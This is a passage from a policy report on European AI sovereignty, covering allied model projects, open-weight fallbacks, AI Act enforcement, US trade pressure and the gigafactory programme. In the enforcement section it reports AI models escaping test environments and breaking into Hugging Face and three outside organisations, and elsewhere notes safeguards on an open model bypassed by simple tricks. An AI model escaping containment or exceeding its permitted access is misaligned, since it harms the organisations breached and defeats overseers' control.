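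His main hope is Nvidia, which wants more customers and has much more influence in Washington than Anthropic has. If that failed, the allies would use what he calls a "coercion shield", threatening to hold back extreme ultraviolet machines, raw materials and perhaps Korean and Japanese memory chips. Washington would have to concede less than under the ECFR plan to trade lithography for compute or model access, since it would only have to let existing sales continue. His approach relies on American officials dismissing the project's chances, which would become less likely as the project progressed. It also requires the kind of explicit threat that the Dutch have avoided even over the MATCH Act.

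An embargo would stop the project from growing, though the chips it had already installed would keep working. At current rates of expansion, a laboratory that cannot buy more chips soon falls behind.

A less familiar weakness is that a new project would have no frontier coding agents of its own. Leicht expects AI agents to outnumber people at a leading laboratory by 2027, and to write and run most of the code. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. Leicht suggests paying OpenAI a premium, or offering to run a developer's agents on the project's own computers, but an order like the one in June could end either arrangement immediately. Open-weight models could do part of the work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese ones, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the same coding tasks as Anthropic's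 products. Once the project had a good model, it could use agents running on that model to build the next one.

Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. Some of the world's most cautious governments would have to stake their finances on a bet they consider speculative, and keep paying while AI grew less popular with voters. Reaching the frontier would help for only about three months unless the project also found enough customers to pay for the next model. He thinks the Commission tends to shrink ambitious plans until they are useless, and that a cheaper version of this one would not be worth having. guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, replies that allies should first pool the leverage they already have, because both strategies need a lasting coalition and pooling leverage would cost $500 billion less to try.

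### A shared model a step or two behind

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that competition should keep AI prices down, because a company can change its AI provider more easily than a user can leave Facebook, where all their friends are. Open-weight models limit prices further. In spring 2026, the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million units of output, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. They conclude that most of the profit will go to chip makers and to businesses that learn to use AI well, not to model developers.

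On this view, Europe needs the market to stay competitive but doesn't need a frontier model. A coalition would therefore pay for an open-weight model one or two tiers behind the best, which would give Europe an alternative if Washington rationed access or one company locked in its customers. If neither happened, the computers would serve as ordinary infrastructure. The project is described as "probably affordable", but no price is given. One reader objected that if models are becoming a cheap commodity, Europe should use existing ones rather than pay to make another. The answer would be that the model is insurance, although insurance is harder to justify when Chinese companies give away similar models.

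A month before the shutdown, *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposed a still cheaper option called "AI latency". The idea is borrowed from countries such as Japan that could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but have chosen not to. Europe would keep the ability to produce a good-enough model in a crisis. A permanent laboratory would practise adapting existing open-weight models, as Singapore's SEA-LION programme does. Participating countries would share data and computers, train engineers, and get used to switching between suppliers in government work. They would also agree in advance what counts as a crisis, the way NATO's Article 5 defines an attack on one member as an attack on all.

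Each country would need a national body to build on. The paper suggests Mistral for France, the Sovereign Tech Agency for Germany, and a larger version of either AISI or the Incubator for AI, a government team, for the UK. This approach would suit the UK better than Leicht's project, because the UK already employs suitable people and Isambard-AI is big enough to adapt models.

The June order would have counted as a crisis by any sensible definition, but it lasted only eighteen days, too short a time for anyone to train a model. The most useful part of the plan would have been the habit of switching models, with an open-weight model already installed and tested on each ministry's tasks. The nuclear comparison also fits deterrence less well than preparation, because other states fear a neighbour that could build a bomb, while an emergency European model would only make a cut-off less painful.

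Leicht rejects the idea of a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders. He argues that if Washington restricts access to models that decide economic and military power, a second-best model will be no substitute, and if it does not, Europe can buy American ones. He accepts that followers have some uses, and would encourage them where ordinary economic policy can do so. But his argument overlooks what happened in June, when the United States withdrew a model briefly and without warning. During such an interruption, a slightly worse model could keep a hospital or a tax office working.

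### How far behind open-weight models are

The value of such a fallback depends on how much worse it would be. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December, gives the newest measurement of the gap. For each leading open-weight model, it identifies the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* make similar comparisons on other tests.

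| Who measured it | What they compared | When (2026) | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability: Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | December | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability: Amazon Ergo (US) | December | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Cyberattack skills: GLM-5.3 (China) | October | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September | About 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | September | About 4.4 months |
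| AISI | Cyberattack skills: GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | July | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | May | 4 months |

The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its maker, Moonshot, published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later.

These figures probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train for. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, yet they still used Fable for daily work. Laboratories also have unreleased models. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and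 colleagues assume, 114 days passed before the public could use Fable. If the model that Kimi K3.1 Pro has just matched was released after a similar delay, the gap would be nearly seven months rather than three.

There is no clear trend in how far open models lag behind the leading ones. Cloutier and colleagues divide recent history into three eras and find that open models caught up in about half the time in each era as in the one before, down to five or six months in the present era of AI agents. They expect rivals to keep working out what the leaders did, partly by distillation. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* also estimated that Kimi K3 had cut the gap from six to nine months to perhaps three to five. But Epoch AI reported an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four the following May. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December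 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin did not take the forecast entirely seriously, because the lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

The best argument that the gap will widen is that followers learn by using the leader's models, and would learn less if the leader stopped selling them. Leicht adds that a laboratory with better private coding agents improves faster than rivals that cannot buy them. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press to end open releases once the models become dangerous enough. That has not happened yet. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

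The strongest open-weight models come from China, which matters for Europe because Moonshot or the Chinese government could decide not to publish the next one. Amazon's Ergo is an American alternative, about three months behind the Chinese models. Ergo also gives reason to doubt the plan for a shared European model, because Amazon has far more computing power than any European developer and still released a model six months behind the leading ones.

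### Mistral's strategy

The Next Web reported that Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in late October. Five weeks later, the leading open-weight model by Raschka's count was Kimi K3.1 Pro, not Large 4.

Mistral no longer relies on its models alone. Brookings describes its expansion into European data centres, where it runs its own and other developers' models for customers in the region. This fits Garicano and Saa-Requejo's view that the money is in the layers around the model. It would also be useful in a cut-off, because a French company with its own computers could offer customers whichever open-weight model was best at the time, including a Chinese one. But Mistral increasingly depends on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for finance and customers, and Brookings doubts that a company of its size justifies separate national efforts. Leicht values Mistral's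 staff but thinks top researchers regard the company as a failed contender, so he would absorb it into the allied project and drop the name.

### Where a few months matter

A few months can decide whether attackers or defenders find a software flaw first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, in April 2026, and the defenders in Project Glasswing used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a Chinese open-weight model could also build complete attacks by itself. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but Epoch AI estimates a similar gap. In an October test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the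 Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 per version.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who have the best closed models. A European bank without access to those models gets no such time, because criminals can download an open equivalent as soon as the bank can. A shared European open-weight model would have the same drawback, and publishing a highly capable one would give attackers its capabilities permanently. A closed model for trusted defenders would avoid that but depart from Garicano and Saa-Requejo's plan to keep the weights open by default.

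General scores can understate the gap between models on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes tests by AISI and its American counterpart in which leading American models achieved a full exploit in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 achieved none. But older or weaker models still help with defence. The Decoder also reports that the AI company Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off an intrusion attempt by OpenAI's models.

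The US government has its own reasons to dislike allies building models that trail American ones. When 80,000 Hours asked Leicht why allies should not promise to stay four months behind, he answered that American agencies would then have only four months to prepare for each dangerous new capability before terrorists could download it, and American companies would have only four months to earn money from each model before a free one undercut them.

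In most office work, however, using a six-month-old model rarely holds people back. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that uses AI to look for fraud. A newer model might spot a few more suspicious returns, but officials must still justify each decision in law and defend it on appeal. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also note that the United States spent $27 billion on digitising hospital records from 2009, and that doctors now spend about half their day filling them in. Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.7 times as long. It finds that either kind will do for tasks that would take a person less than eight hours.

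Software and scientific research fall in between. If better models speed up the work that produces the next models, or the next drug, a small lead can compound. Interconnects argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open ones are always catching up. A European software company might therefore lose business during a six-month cut-off that a town hall would hardly notice. A fallback model makes sense for most of what European governments do today, but it would not protect the companies and cyber-defenders that most need the newest model.

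### Owning some layers and renting others

Under what Brookings calls "modular sovereignty", allies would pool whatever needs scale, including large training runs, some research on general models, computing centres, testing, energy investment and shared datasets. Companies and national governments would keep control of applications, languages and sector-specific uses. The allies would still buy American processors, models and cloud services, and would use Chinese or other open-weight models where they could adapt them safely and cheaply.

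The plan concentrates on AI in factories, machines and infrastructure, where American companies are less entrenched. China is already strong there, with 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so Brookings advises against competing on price. It suggests focusing on power grids, hospitals, railways, ports and defence, where a buyer may refuse a Chinese system however cheap it is. Governments could be the first customers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and 1% of that would be twice the public money in the gigafactory tender. Chatham House suggests a narrower plan, in which a country tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain.

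Brookings would begin with Noetra, a Japanese venture backed by 44 companies and organisations that is developing models for robots and industry. It plans to produce a general model around 2028 and a robotics model around 2030. Its computing cluster will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so even with its own models it would still depend on an American supplier. Brookings also recommends that allies buy chips together, keep a stockpile, and maintain open-weight models as a fallback. These measures would have softened the June shutdown for most users, but European cyber-defenders would still have had to wait for Washington to restore access to Mythos.

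Selective capacity would also be expensive. Brookings expects it to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, including energy, chips and the cost of adapting factories. That is close to Leicht's total and well above the tens of billions that existing European and national programmes could plausibly provide. Common EU borrowing could close some of the gap if member states agreed to it. The spending would be easier to defend than Leicht's, since a power line or a hospital system stays useful even if the allies never produce a good model.

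Washington might object even to this. In late June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. The apparent target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the draft did not name China, and Brookings warns that its wording could also cover a joint project between Europe, Japan and South Korea.

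## Using the EU's market and AI law

The EU already has an AI law that binds American developers selling there. Supporters see it as a way to influence models that Europe cannot build, because companies that want European customers must comply with it.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, has made the best-known case for this kind of power. As *Is there still a Brussels Effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) recounts, she used the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 paper for the EU's ability to shape business practice worldwide by acting alone. This can happen because companies follow EU rules everywhere to avoid the higher cost of a separate European product, or because other governments copy the rules.

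All of this relies on the threat of exclusion from the EU market. In *Comment la technologie redessine l’ordre mondial*, Bradford (2026) gives the example of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who suggested that the company might leave the EU over its rules but withdrew the threat within days. (She dates this to early 2026, but it happened in May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act.) In Carnegie Europe's May 2026 debate *Can Europe Rival the United States and China?*, Bradford said that many American technology giants get 20–25% of their revenue from Europe. Younger AI developers may depend less on the European market.

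In September Bradford applied her argument to the Fable shutdown in *Pour une souveraineté technologique sélective* (2026), an essay in Le Grand Continent. She wants Europe to avoid both the illusion of complete technological independence and resignation to being a vassal. Her May essay suggests what she would have Europe prioritise. In it she thought Europe unlikely to match American or Chinese language models, and advised it to concentrate on applications where neither country has a built-in advantage, while using its law to set limits for developers everywhere.

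Silicon Continent's *The smart second mover* proposes using the same market for a more commercial purpose. The EU would require AI companies to adopt standard interfaces and let customers take their data with them. This would reduce the lock-in that Caffarra and Kaltheuner fear, since a manufacturer could change models without rebuilding its systems.

### What the AI Act requires of developers

The Act calls models such as Claude and GPT "general-purpose AI models". Since August 2025 their developers have had to keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

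Developers have heavier duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold for a frontier model. Developers must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Centre for Future Generations lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Centre wants the EU to promote the code as a global safety baseline.

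Under one proposal, developers would have to sign the code before they could get European industrial data or partner with a European factory. This would put pressure on Meta and xAI, but the EU would gain little from the companies that have already signed. It would also be hard to enforce, because thousands of separate firms own the data and factories, and the Commission has no general power to stop them from working with whichever developer they like. A condition attached to public money, such as a subsidy for a joint venture, would be easier to apply.

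The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and other information. If the answers are inadequate, or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, using outside experts and, if necessary, the source code. The Commission can then order the developer to comply or to reduce a risk, and as a last resort it can restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

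For a company that earns 20–25% of its revenue in Europe, the largest possible fine would equal 12–15% of one year's European sales. Paying the fine would cost less than leaving the market, and complying would usually cost even less. Complying could stop being the cheapest option if it required changes that made a model less competitive elsewhere.

### The first inquiries

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names, but a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), says that OpenAI,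 Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies received them.

Two incidents had made the requests urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The Commission's tone was much firmer than it had been in June. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it was high time for these developers to "get their house in order". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Regnier also mentioned recalling models, the first time the Commission had done so in connection with particular incidents.

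By October the inquiries had narrowed to the two companies. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating both. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, said the Office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Huxiu includes both companies in the August round, but later reports date their requests to October, so each may have received more than one.

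On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

 

The decision could slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. Its spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

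So far, the EU has made two of the most important American developers answer its questions, which the UK could not have done because it has no equivalent law. But nobody has reported that either company changed a model or its testing because of the EU's requests.

### Where the law loses its hold

Most of the Act's duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. Huxiu points out that the legal definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. Both breaches happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them.

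The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale. Under Commission guidelines, a model's life starts with its main training run. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument is stronger for a model that the company later sells in the EU than for one it never releases.

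The dispute matters because the important decisions often come early, and a regulator that waits for the finished product can only deal with their results. Huxiu describes findings by security experts that OpenAI staff noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue, and that this entrenched the behaviour in the model.

| Situation | Example | What the Commission can do under the Act |
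|---|---|---|
| The model is on sale in the EU | Fable 5 since July 2026 | Demand information, test it, order changes, recall it and fine the developer |
| The developer is still testing it | OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face breach | Ask questions, though its power to impose penalties is disputed |
| The developer keeps it out of the EU | Meta's multimodal Llama models in 2024 | Very little |
| The US government bars its export | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Nothing that would restore access |

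Meta withheld its models in 2024 because it considered European regulation too unpredictable. For a country worried about access, the main drawback of relying on regulation is that strict rules can lead a developer to launch late or stay away.

The AI Act lets the Commission keep a model out of Europe, but not make a developer offer one there, so it didn't help the EU while it waited to test Mythos. When the US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, the Commission could hardly fine Anthropic for obeying. Nor could it have retaliated by recalling other American models, because the Act allows recalls only to enforce its rules or reduce a risk. A recall would also have left Europeans with fewer models, and Europe would lose more by excluding American models as they improve.

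The EU could in theory pass a law requiring any company that sells AI there to offer Europeans its newest models on equal terms. This would make compulsory the access parity that Leicht wants to obtain by contract. But an American export order would override such a law, as it would a contract, and a company could avoid the duty by leaving the EU market.

Tech Policy Press' *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* distinguishes the authority to regulate a technology from control over what makes it powerful. In its action plan on cybersecurity and AI of 7 July, the Commission similarly acknowledged that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and that opaque processes often determine who gets access to them.

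### American pressure on EU rules

The United States can also punish the EU for regulating. In the Carnegie Europe debate, Bradford said that the Trump administration had singled out European laws on privacy, online content and competition, and was now linking them to tariffs and the withdrawal of security guarantees. She considered the withdrawal of security guarantees the graver threat. She had not foreseen such threats when she wrote her book on the Brussels effect. *Defending EU Democracy and Sovereignty from the New Geopolitics of Technology* argues that the United States uses Europe's dependence on its technology to press for changes to European rules.

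The EU and the United States issued a joint statement on their trade deal on 21 August 2025. The United States capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15%. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres and to adopt American security requirements to keep the technology from leaking to rivals. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms operators wanted to charge companies that send large amounts of data. The statement did not mention the AI Act.

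Four days later President Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations discriminated against American companies. In November Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on steel and aluminium to looser digital rules. In December, after the Commission fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million under the EU's online-content law, the US trade representative's office threatened to restrict European service companies, naming Mistral, SAP and Siemens among others. Bradford concludes that submission has failed and that each concession invites another demand. Trump's threat, made within days of the August statement, supports her conclusion.

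The EU is particularly vulnerable to the threat over chips because its AI plans depend on Nvidia. If the Commission recalled an American model, Washington could respond by delaying processors for the planned gigafactories. The European market meets the first of Dylan's three conditions, since American companies could not soon replace it. It is much less clear that Europe could withstand the retaliation.

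### What Washington obtained and what Europeans wanted anyway

The promise to buy chips probably changed little, because European data centres would mostly have bought American processors anyway, and $40 billion is roughly what the EU and private investors plan to spend on all seven gigafactories. The statement is also not legally binding, and the Commission cannot order private companies to buy anything. The promise to adopt American security requirements may matter more, because it could give the US government a say in who uses advanced computers in Europe.

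The delay to part of the AI Act has a different origin. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring or lending, would have taken effect six days later, but the amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment also tightened the law by banning apps that create fake nude images of real people.

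European companies and governments had asked for this delay. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. In November, France and Germany asked for the high-risk rules to be postponed by a year. The technical standards companies needed to comply were also late. *Postcard from Brussels*, a newsletter, attributes the wider change of mood to Mario Draghi's report on competitiveness and to the dominance of the centre-right European People's Party in the EU's institutions. Draghi published his report in September 2024, before Trump won his second term.

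The choice of which rules to delay also suggests that the amendment was not mainly a concession to the United States. It delayed the high-risk duties, which affect many European manufacturers, banks and hospitals, along with their American suppliers. A concession would more likely have delayed the duties on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American frontier developers, but those became enforceable on schedule. The US government had objected to the draft code of practice for these models in April 2025, and the Commission published the final version three months later anyway.

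American threats may still have helped Europeans who wanted weaker rules. Giving in to pressure is also easier to hide in enforcement than in legislation, since the Commission can postpone an investigation or settle for a small fine without changing the law. Schwab and colleagues report that Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. He thinks the EU can no longer regulate foreign technology with little public attention, as it once could. The decision on whether to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI will be an early test of his view.

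The delay could hurt the EU abroad even if its causes were domestic. Csernatoni (2025) warned in *The EU's AI Power Play* that the turn towards deregulation could damage the EU's credibility as a standard-setter. Other governments have less reason to copy a law that the EU is already revising.

### Whether other middle powers have followed

Other middle powers have adopted much of the EU's vocabulary but few of its obligations. Schwab and colleagues examined rules in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

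Most of these countries regulate the companies that use AI, often through authorities that predate general-purpose models. This is easier for a government that hosts no frontier developer, because banks and hospitals cannot move abroad as easily as an American company can stop selling there. It also leaves decisions about the model's design to others.

South Korea has come closer to the EU's approach than most countries. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large systems to assess and reduce risks. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for developers, but the drafts may change. Japan's 2025 law relies on cooperation and has no penalties, and Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025. The UK has postponed a general AI law. Its much smaller market would also make it harder for the UK than for the EU to impose one on a company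 willing to leave.

The EU may have more influence through companies than through other governments. Schwab and colleagues summarise one argument that its AI rules won't change what companies sell elsewhere, and one that they will. The first is based on a contrast with the EU's data-protection law, which led companies to rebuild their systems for storing and handling data, leaving them little reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. With AI, however, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra documents only for European customers, so the rest of the world gains nothing. The second argument is that the code of practice covers the safety of the model itself. If a developer has to retrain a model to make it safer, it will probably sell the safer version everywhere, since maintaining two would be expensive.

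The second argument applies to only part of the Act, but that part covers the risks that most concern governments. The argument also depends on the AI Office demanding changes to models, but the Office's known requests so far have been for information.

Some of the closest parallels to the EU's rules are in American states. California's law on frontier models requires developers to report critical safety incidents, although its categories of harm differ from the EU's. According to Huxiu, Illinois has gone further than the EU in one respect, by regulating models when they are developed and not only when they are released. These states have power over American developers that no foreign government has, because the companies and their staff are in the United States.

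## Why the EU struggles to act as one

The Commission can question OpenAI and Anthropic because the member states gave it that power in the AI Act. The member states have kept most of the other powers that matter for AI, so withholding machines, offering data-centre sites or building a European model requires decisions by national governments, whose interests differ.

Calcara (2026) argues in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* that Europe already has leverage but struggles to use it collectively. If so, faster common decisions would solve much of the problem. But if the weakness has other causes, such as dependence on American defence, even a united EU might get little from Washington.

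### Who decides what

The EU acts as one in trade. The Commission proposes tariffs and negotiates agreements for all 27 countries. National governments usually approve them by qualified majority, which means at least 15 countries with at least 65% of the EU's population. The AI Act also applies across the single market.

National security remains each country's responsibility under the EU treaties. Governments also choose their own energy sources, and national or local authorities issue permits for power lines and data centres. The EU's budget is only about 1% of its members' combined income, so most public money for AI has to come from national treasuries.

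Export licensing is split between the EU and its member states. The EU keeps a common list of dual-use goods, but national officials grant or refuse each licence, and a government can add items of its own. Calcara names the Netherlands, Spain, Germany and Lithuania among those that have. The Commission has argued that the lack of a common voice exposes individual countries to pressure, but some governments want it to stay out. Calcara quotes their view that "the Commission has no role to play", although the remark comes from a dispute over arms exports.

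The Anti-Coercion Instrument offers a way around this division, because it covers exports as well as imports. A qualified majority is enough and no single country has a veto, so Calcara goes too far in believing that its design ties the EU to its least willing members. The bigger drawback in an emergency is that the process is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide whether it amounts to coercion, whereas the controls on Fable 5 ended after eighteen days.

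### Who pays and who benefits

Suppose the EU wanted the Dutch government to delay deliveries of EUV machines until Washington guaranteed European access to frontier models. The table assumes that each country would benefit from that access in proportion to its GDP.

| Country | Who decides? | Who pays? | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | The Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports | ASML, its Dutch suppliers and the Dutch treasury; Washington would probably retaliate here first | About 6% |
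| Germany | No say over ASML's licences | Zeiss and Trumpf, through lost orders | About 24% |
| France | No say over ASML's licences | Few companies directly | About 16% |
| The other 24 | No say over ASML's licences | Few companies directly | About 54% |

If the delay cost the Netherlands €1 billion, the EU as a whole would have to gain about €16 billion for the Dutch to break even. If the EU gained only €10 billion, the threat would still benefit the bloc overall, but the Netherlands, the one country able to carry it out, would lose money.

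Other governments could change this by promising to compensate the Dutch for American retaliation. They would have to agree on the sum before making the threat, or Washington would not take the threat seriously, but nobody could know in advance how much the retaliation would cost. The EU has no standing fund for such compensation, and the Dutch negotiated with Washington over ASML between 2022 and 2024 without any promise of it.

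Many EU governments volunteer to host large data centres because they bring construction work, tax revenue and prestige. The EU then has trouble concentrating its money on a few good sites, and an American company can play one government off against another.

### The January 2025 chip rule

The United States can also divide the member states by treating them differently. The Biden administration's chip rule of January 2025 let ten of them, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands, buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. The other 17 needed licences and faced limits on quantity. Calcara notes that Greece, Portugal, Poland and the three Baltic states were among the 17 despite strongly supporting American security initiatives. The official concern was that some countries could not stop smugglers from sending chips on to China or Russia.

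The rule also divided the single market. A cloud company could have filled a data centre in Munich with Nvidia processors but would have needed American permission to do the same in Prague.

The Commission responded mildly. Henna Virkkunen and the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, issued a joint statement of concern that described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and made no threats. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but it cited the burden on American companies and the harm to American innovation. Calcara observes that it did not dwell on the effect on allies.

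The 17 restricted states had the most to lose, but they could not have forced a stronger EU response on their own. They have about 30% of the EU's population, so they would have needed at least three of the exempt countries to reach a qualified majority. Those countries would have risked their own exemption to help the others. The split therefore made a common European response much harder, though nothing suggests that the Biden administration intended this.

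### The gigafactory programme

The gigafactories are the EU's largest attempt to build AI capacity together. The Commission announced them in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for these computing centres. The Commission said an informal call drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states. The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reported that by June 2026 only about ten groups still looked likely to bid. Maria Nowicka, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said she had lost count of how many times the Commission had postponed its criteria.

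The tender opened on 30 July 2026, more than seventeen months after the announcement. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes up to four medium sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000 each. All seven sites would give the EU at least 600,000 chips, a fifth of the number in Leicht's allied project.

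| Source of money | Amount | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget to 2027 | About €1 billion | Committed |
| EU budget from 2028 | Up to €4 billion | Depends on the next long-term budget |
| Member states | At least as much as the EU | Partly pledged |
| Private investors | At least €20 billion | A target |

The public commitment seems to have grown slightly, to €10 billion. Brookings says it has fallen from €20 billion since 2025, but according to The Next Web's breakdown, governments were due to provide only €8.2 billion of that €20 billion in the June version of the plan. The money now has to cover seven sites instead of five, so each would get a little less.

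The EU and the participating states promise to buy computing time once an AI gigafactory is running, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match them. None of the public money pays for construction, so private partners must first raise the whole investment. They also cover the operating costs, according to *The AI Gigafactory*, an article in Internet Policy Review.

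#### Rivalry over sites

EuroHPC, the joint body that runs the EU's supercomputers, is in charge of the tender for the AI gigafactories programme. The programme will probably spread its chips over at least seven member states, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). This makes it easier for governments to support the programme, but it adds to the fragmentation that already weakens Europe's computing capacity.

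Governments began claiming sites as soon as the call for AI gigafactories opened. The German government insisted on winning one, according to the news report *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren* (2026). A month later, Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said he was completely convinced that his country's bid would be among the first to succeed, according to Europa Press' *López confía en que España acoja una de las tres primeras gigafactorías* (2026). The Good Lobby, a campaign group, lists Vienna, Prague and the small Catalan town of Móra la Nova among the places lobbying for a gigafactory.

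Bids within Germany are also competing with each other. In notes on the likely bidders, Lockwood lists a possible partnership between Deutsche Telekom and the Canadian investor Brookfield, and a separate bid near Schweinfurt led by the state of Bavaria rather than an industrial company.

Spain and Portugal together promised €200 million for the first phase of an AI gigafactory but had still not reached an agreement by late October, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The Spanish consortium now includes the Catalan government, Banco Santander and Telefónica, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) lists no Portuguese partner. Finland, Estonia and Latvia have cooperated more successfully. Nokia leads their joint bid for a site beside an existing supercomputer in Kajaani,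 where Finland already has the power and the buildings.

#### Progress since July

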